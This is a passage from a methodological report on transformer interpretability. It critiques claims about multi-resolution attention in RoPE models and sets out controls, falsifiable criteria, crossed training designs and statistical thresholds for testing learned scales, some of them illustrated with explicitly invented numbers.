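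The main table has another hint that attention sinks lower scale sensitivity. Standard software puts a BOS token in front of the text for Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which have scale sensitivities of 0.030 to 0.038, but not for Qwen or Pythia, which have 0.058 to 0.082. A fixed first token would make the sink more stable, though the two groups also differ in their training. The checkpoint table doesn't fit this explanation, because sinks form during training and should lower scale sensitivity, but in the table it rises.

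Sinks may affect the frequency measures less, because the Hann window multiplies the sink by zero if the attention list starts at the first token. If the list ends at the current token, the window also removes most of the attention to the most recent tokens, which is the most local attention. Recalculating every measure without the first column would show how much the sinks matter.

### What the same team did next

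The 2024 version states that it didn't study whether RoPE causes the behaviour or how the behaviour emerges in training. The 2025 version addresses these gaps with a comparison between encodings and measurements at checkpoints, but neither supports the original claim well. Its limitations section mentions the small number of checkpoints and the reliance on English text, but not the differences between the comparison models.

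In their 2026 study of absolute position, Ruscio and colleagues cite the wavelet paper only for its evidence that attention patterns contain traces of absolute position, and they don't return to the wavelet measures. They use controls that the wavelet paper lacks, including random tokens, models with the causal mask switched off, and a null of 500 random permutations for each head. The position structure they traced to the causal mask could also explain some of the patterns in the wavelet study.

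One of these controls was switching off 52 random heads, which reduced the measured trace of absolute position by 17%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the sink reduced it by 8%. Without the control, that 8% drop might have wrongly suggested that those heads carry the trace.

### Heads do differ in range

There is good evidence that some heads attend locally and others globally. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes heads that attend only to the preceding token and others that attend to the whole sequence. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), researchers commonly contrast a local majority with a smaller group of heads that retrieve information from far back in the text.

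Ruscio and colleagues illustrate this range with a heatmap of Pythia 12B that has pronounced vertical stripes. In the 2024 version, they take the stripes to mean that heads keep their roles from layer to layer. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so there is no obvious reason for head 12 in one layer to resemble head 12 in the next. A histogram of each layer's ratios would avoid this problem and show whether the heads form separate groups or a continuous range.

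Local heads don't depend on RoPE. Li studied seven language models, including GPT-2, and found previous-token heads in models with and without RoPE. But the encoding does affect how the heads work. Li multiplied each head's query and key weights together and measured how much the product rotates vectors rather than stretching them. In the three models with RoPE, the five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank between the 79th and 89th percentiles on this measure. In the four models with other encodings, the median was between the 14th and 26th. If the labels were random, the probability of a perfect separation like this would be 1/35, or 0.029.

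Li also trained small transformers from scratch, with five random starts for each condition. When a penalty suppressed the rotational part of RoPE's effect, previous-token heads still formed, but the models took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task. RoPE therefore favours one way of building these heads, but networks can learn another.

Heads also differ in which RoPE frequencies they use. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gave models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families lists of names and favourite colours, then swapped blocks of the list. A head was following position if its attention stayed in the same places, and content if its attention moved with the names. Attention based on position generally came from higher frequencies and attention based on content from lower ones. *Chimera* (2026) reports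 a related pattern in image and video generation models, where local heads rely on fast rotations and far-reaching heads on very slow ones.

Urrutia and colleagues then tested the effect of frequency directly by training one-layer models with a single rotation frequency. The models could learn to output the symbol at a given position only if the frequency was high enough, and to find the number attached to a given symbol only if the frequency was low enough. Finding the most recent occurrence of a symbol, a task that combined the two, required two frequencies.

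This is good evidence that frequencies matter for what a head can do, but it doesn't show that heads use low frequencies to process language at a coarser resolution. A head that uses RoPE's lowest frequencies to find one matching name far back in the text puts nearly all its attention on a single token. The spectrum of that attention is flat, so by Ruscio and colleagues' measures, three quarters of its power would still fall in the middle and high bands.

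## Designing the comparison that a multi-resolution claim needs

Most of the measures in the wavelet study could not have produced evidence against its claim. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would show that a network lacks multi-resolution features. They also need training data with known scales, a way to change only the position encoding, and enough networks to tell a real difference from chance.

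### Five criteria that a network can fail

Take attention heads as an example. For each head, average the attention at every distance over many texts, leaving out the first token because of attention sinks. The head's preferred scale is the distance over which this average falls to 37% of its starting value. Some heads don't fade with distance at all, and the researcher should report how many. A claim that the network learned features at two scales then has to meet five criteria:

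1. Within each network, a histogram of preferred scales has two peaks at least a factor of four apart, with a valley no more than half as high as the lower peak.
2. The peaks are clearer than in untrained networks, in networks trained on data with a single scale, and in surrogate data.
3. New training runs produce peaks at about the same scales.
4. When the scales in the training data change, the peaks move with them.
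5. Removing the heads in one peak mainly harms performance at that scale.

The factor of four and the half-height valley are example thresholds, and others are reasonable if the researcher fixes them in advance. Each bar of the histogram should cover the same ratio, such as a doubling. Suppose that in an invented network, 30 heads prefer 8 to 16 tokens, 6 prefer 64 to 128, and 24 prefer 512 to 1,024. The valley is then a quarter as high as the lower peak, so the network meets the first criterion.

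Each histogram has to come from one network, because combining networks that each have a different single scale would produce several peaks, as with the pooled grid-cell networks.

### Planting known scales in the data

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial process with an adjustable length scale. The process has three hidden states. At each step it either stays in its current state or moves to one of the other two, each with probability m, and then emits one of three letters. Each state has its own most likely letter. The transformers receive only the letters and learn to predict the next one.

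In theory, the influence of a letter n steps back should fade as (1 − 3m)ⁿ, and attention in the one-layer networks faded at about that rate, almost regardless of the letters. Influence should fall to 37% over 1.7 tokens when m is 0.15, over 6 tokens when it is 0.05 and over 33 tokens when it is 0.01. The theory also predicts that a single head will fail when m is above 1/3. In that case 1 − 3m is negative, so the influence alternates in sign from one token to the next, and a single head can't produce this pattern because attention shares can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks did worse on such data and that adding a second head solved the problem.

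Each of these data sets has one scale. A data set with two scales can be made by running a fast process and a slow one side by side and giving every pair of letters its own token, which takes nine tokens. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes this way. They predicted that capturing 95% of the variance in the network's activations would take 135 dimensions if the network tracked the processes jointly and 10 if it tracked them separately. It took about 100 dimensions in the untrained network and 11 in the trained one. Transformers can therefore separate processes that share a token stream, even when the tokens don't mark them as separate.

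Data set A could combine scales of 16 and 600 tokens, and data set B scales of 48 and 1,800. A third data set should have only one scale, to check that the method doesn't always find two peaks. The slow process's letters should give only weak evidence about its state. Otherwise a few recent letters would reveal the state, and the network wouldn't need a long memory.

### Changing the base of RoPE

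The constant 10,000 in the formula for RoPE's frequencies is called the base. A larger base stretches every wavelength except the first. With 128 coordinates per head, the middle pair, number 33, has a wavelength of 2π√base tokens:

| pair | base 10,000 | base 500,000 | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 17 | 63 | 167 | 2.7 |
| 33 | 628 | 4,443 | 7.1 |
| 49 | 6,283 | 118,000 | 18.8 |

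If a head gets its preferred scale from the middle pair, that scale should become 7.1 times as long in a network trained with the higher base. If the head learned the scale from the data, the scale should stay the same when only the base changes. Crossing the two bases with data sets A and B separates these explanations. The table follows the slow peak, with invented numbers:

| | base 10,000, data A | base 10,000, data B | base 500,000, data A | base 500,000, data B |
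|---|---|---|---|---|
| planted scale | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,800 |
| peak set by the encoding | 600 | 600 | 4,240 | 4,240 |
| peak learned from the data | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,800 |
| mixed outcome | 600 | 1,300 | 890 | 1,920 |

In the mixed outcome, tripling the planted scale multiplies the peak by 1,300/600 = 2.17. On a logarithmic scale, the peak shifts by ln 2.17/ln 3, or 70%, of the change in the data. By the same calculation, it shifts by ln 1.48/ln 7.07, or 20%, of the change in the encoding. So both the data and the encoding influence the scale, and the data has more effect.

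An average can hide the fact that some heads follow the data and others follow the encoding. The histogram would then have two peaks even if the data contained only one scale. The slow peak might instead move with the data and the fast peak with the encoding, in which case the network learned only one scale.

Changing the base is a poor test of the fast peak, because a wavelength of 16 tokens only becomes 24. Dividing every position number by three works better, since it makes all the wavelengths three times as long.

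The choice of axis can also reverse the conclusion. If a heatmap's axis shows pair numbers, a band caused by the encoding stays at pair 33 when the base changes, while a band that keeps its wavelength of 628 tokens moves to around pairs 23 and 24. Someone who expected learned patterns to stay in place would mistake one for the other, so it is safer to label the axis by wavelength in tokens.

This version takes a lot of compute because the texts must be several times longer than the longest scale under test. A version with bases of 100 and 10,000 takes less, because changing between them moves the middle wavelength from 63 to 628 tokens.

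Repeating the measurements on untrained copies of all four kinds of network takes very little compute. The comparison also needs a check that the trained networks perform about equally well, because the encoding can affect how well a network learns the task. In Ito and colleagues' grid puzzle, RoPE networks solved 80.5% of new puzzles, compared with 97.7% for networks given the true two-dimensional layout. If one group learns the task badly, that alone may explain a missing peak.

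### Removing one scale at a time

With planted data, one can measure performance on each process separately. To get the predicted probability of a letter in the slow process, add up the probabilities of the three tokens that contain it. Ablating each group of heads should then give a result like this one, again with invented numbers:

| heads removed | extra loss, fast process | extra loss, slow process |
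|---|---|---|
| fast peak | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| slow peak | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| equally many random heads | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If removing either group damaged both processes equally, the heads might still matter, but not as detectors of a particular scale.

### How many networks to train

Heads in the same network trained together and aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of networks. In an exact permutation test, the number of ways to divide the networks into two groups limits how small the p-value can be:

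| networks per group | possible divisions | smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With three networks in each group, the lowest p-value a rank test can give is 0.05, and only if the groups separate perfectly. With five in each, the p-value stays below 0.05 even if 4 of the 25 pairwise comparisons go the wrong way. The crossed design with five random starts requires training 20 networks, plus at least five more for the single-scale data.

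The overall claim requires all five criteria, so each can be tested at the 0.05 level without correcting for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one criterion is false, and there is at most a 5% chance that it passes its test anyway. This reasoning doesn't hold if a researcher tries several layers or definitions of scale and reports the best, unless they test that choice on new networks and texts.

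*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) is a good example of such a procedure. X trained 15 small transformers on hidden processes, using five random starts at each of three levels of difficulty. For the analysis, X split a separate set of sequences into 60% for fitting, 20% for selection and 20% held back for the final results. X fixed the main procedure before the final runs but did not register it publicly, and added more controls later.

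One of those controls compared trained networks with untrained ones at medium difficulty, and a paired t test gave p = 0.0086. That test assumes the differences are normally distributed. An exact sign-flip test doesn't, but five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so its two-sided p-value can't go below 0.0625. The improvement may well be real, but five pairs are too few to establish it without assuming normality.

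### Predicting the picture before looking

When a theory specifies the pattern in advance, researchers have even less room to choose a convenient measure afterwards. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the same three-state process and calculated the belief state a perfect predictor would need, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far.

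Take m = 0.15, and let each state emit its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Before any letters, the three states are equally likely. After an A, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. To update them, first allow for the possible move, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48 for state 1 and 0.26 for each of the others. Then multiply by how likely each state is to emit the next letter, and rescale so that the total is 1:

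| letters so far | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. Plotting the points for all possible sequences gives a fractal. The last letter determines the region of the triangle, the letter before it determines a smaller region inside that one, and so on.

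Shai and colleagues then trained a transformer on the letters and used linear regression to look for a flat plane in its 64-dimensional activations that matched the calculated points. They found the fractal. The regression knows the target, so it could in principle force the picture into shape. But it has only 130 adjustable numbers for two coordinates, and there are already 9,840 sequences of up to eight letters. They also ran several controls:

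- At checkpoints during training, the fractal emerged gradually.
- A regression fitted to 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression put nearly all the points at the centre of the triangle.
- In a second process, different beliefs often lead to the same prediction for the next letter. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-letter predictions (R² = 0.31).

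The result for the second process required combining the activations of all layers. The theory allowed for this but didn't predict which layers would hold the information. Shai and colleagues also said they had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs to update its predictions.

The fractal has detail at every scale, but it isn't evidence of multi-resolution features as this report defines them. A single updating rule produces all the levels, which reflect how far back each letter is. There are no separate groups of units with their own preferred scales.

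### What later tests added

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the predicted patterns in four kinds of network, including recurrent ones. Random networks fitted the patterns poorly, as did a rival theory in which the network remembers only the last three tokens. But in the networks trained by X, regression recovered beliefs no better from trained activations than from untrained ones. At the easiest level, the trained networks had an R² of 0.925, but a record of the last four tokens did equally well.

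These results may be compatible, because R² mostly measures the coarse shape. In a simple fractal where each level is a third the size of the one above, the coarsest level contains 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of the variance, and the first two levels contain 99%. A network that retains only the last two tokens could therefore reach an R² of 0.99 without representing any finer structure, and untrained transformers retain recent tokens. Researchers who claim to have found a fractal should measure the error at each level separately and compare it with the error in untrained networks.

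In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the 2024 network uses the plane that the regression finds. They shifted its activations along the plane and checked whether its predictions changed to match the new beliefs. They also tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

| method | error in reading beliefs | error in predictions after the shift |
|---|---|---|
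| ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.002 |

Ordinary regression produced a plane that showed a near-perfect fractal, but moving along that plane had almost no effect on the predictions. Moving along the plane from ridge regression had the right effect in most cases, although the fractal it showed was visibly distorted.

This happens because ordinary regression sets the weight along each principal component to the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance. Suppose, for illustration, that one component has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5, while a nearly constant one has a covariance of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.000001. Their weights are 0.2 and 100, so the nearly constant component dominates. Ridge regression adds a constant to each variance. If that constant is 0.01, the weights become about 0.2 and 0.01. In the real network,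 a single component with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight. Held-out data didn't reveal the problem, because ordinary regression still read the beliefs more accurately there than ridge regression did.

The network does seem to use beliefs, but the sharpest picture came from the wrong directions. The fractal doesn't depend on this kind of regression, because Piotrowski and colleagues also found it in the top principal components of their networks, which they computed without the target.

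Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues provide further causal evidence in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), using networks trained on two interacting processes. They replaced the part of the activations that carried beliefs about one process with the corresponding part from another sequence. Averaged over five random starts, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new beliefs required. Some other processes could not be steered this way.

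### When retraining costs too much

A large language model can't be retrained 20 times, but researchers can change its input. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They had chosen processes that the models could learn to predict well from the prompt. For each combination of model and process, regression recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they shuffled the beliefs, R² was close to zero. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shuffling test. Replacing the beliefs with unrelated ones made the models' predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use them.

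The same approach could test whether a scale follows the data. One would prompt a model with m = 0.05 and then m = 0.01, and check whether the preferred scale of the relevant heads rises from about 6 to about 33 tokens. Large models may not follow the rule from one-layer networks exactly, but the scale should at least increase. An increase would show that the model adapts to the prompt, not that it learned fixed detectors at those scales in training.

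The encoding is harder to change. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3 uses 500,000, so comparing them requires no new training, but they also differ in their training data and vocabulary. Researchers can also train a finished model a little further with a new base. If a peak then stays where it was, the model may have kept it from its original training. The full crossed design gives stronger evidence about cause, but only for the small models that researchers can afford to train.

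Ordinary text is harder still, because nobody knows its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of latents that form triangles or similar shapes. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. But the random groups were larger, with 17 to 51 latents compared with 4 to 26 in the candidates, and a larger group is more likely to contain one latent that predicts well, which makes the test harder to pass. Levinson seems right to call the findings preliminary.

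### Matching the wording to the result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common error in which researchers measure one quantity but make a claim about another, such as treating a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The table gives wording that each result can support, using the slow scale of 600 tokens as an example.

| result | permitted wording |
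|---|---|
| The heatmap has visible stripes, with no null. | "Drawn this way, the map has stripes at two scales." |
| The pattern is stronger than in suitable null data. | "The pattern is in the numbers." |
| Untrained networks have the same peaks. | "The architecture produces these scales without training." |
| The slow peak moves with the base and not with the data. | "The position encoding sets the slow scale." |
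| The slow peak moves with the data and not with the base. | "The network learned the slow scale from its data." |
| The slow peak moves partly with each. | "The data and the encoding both influence the slow scale," with the two percentages. |
| Only one of two peaks moves with the data. | "The network learned one scale," with the cause of the other if known. |
| A probe reads the structure, but moving along its directions changes nothing. | "A linear map can recover this structure from the activations." |
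| Both peaks meet the first four criteria, with no ablation. | "The network learned to represent structure at two scales." |
| All five criteria hold. | "These networks learned features at two scales and use them on this task." |
| A large model's preferred scale changes with the prompt. | "The model adapts to the scale of its input." |
| None of five networks has a second peak. | "We found no second scale in five runs." (It could still occur in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence.) |
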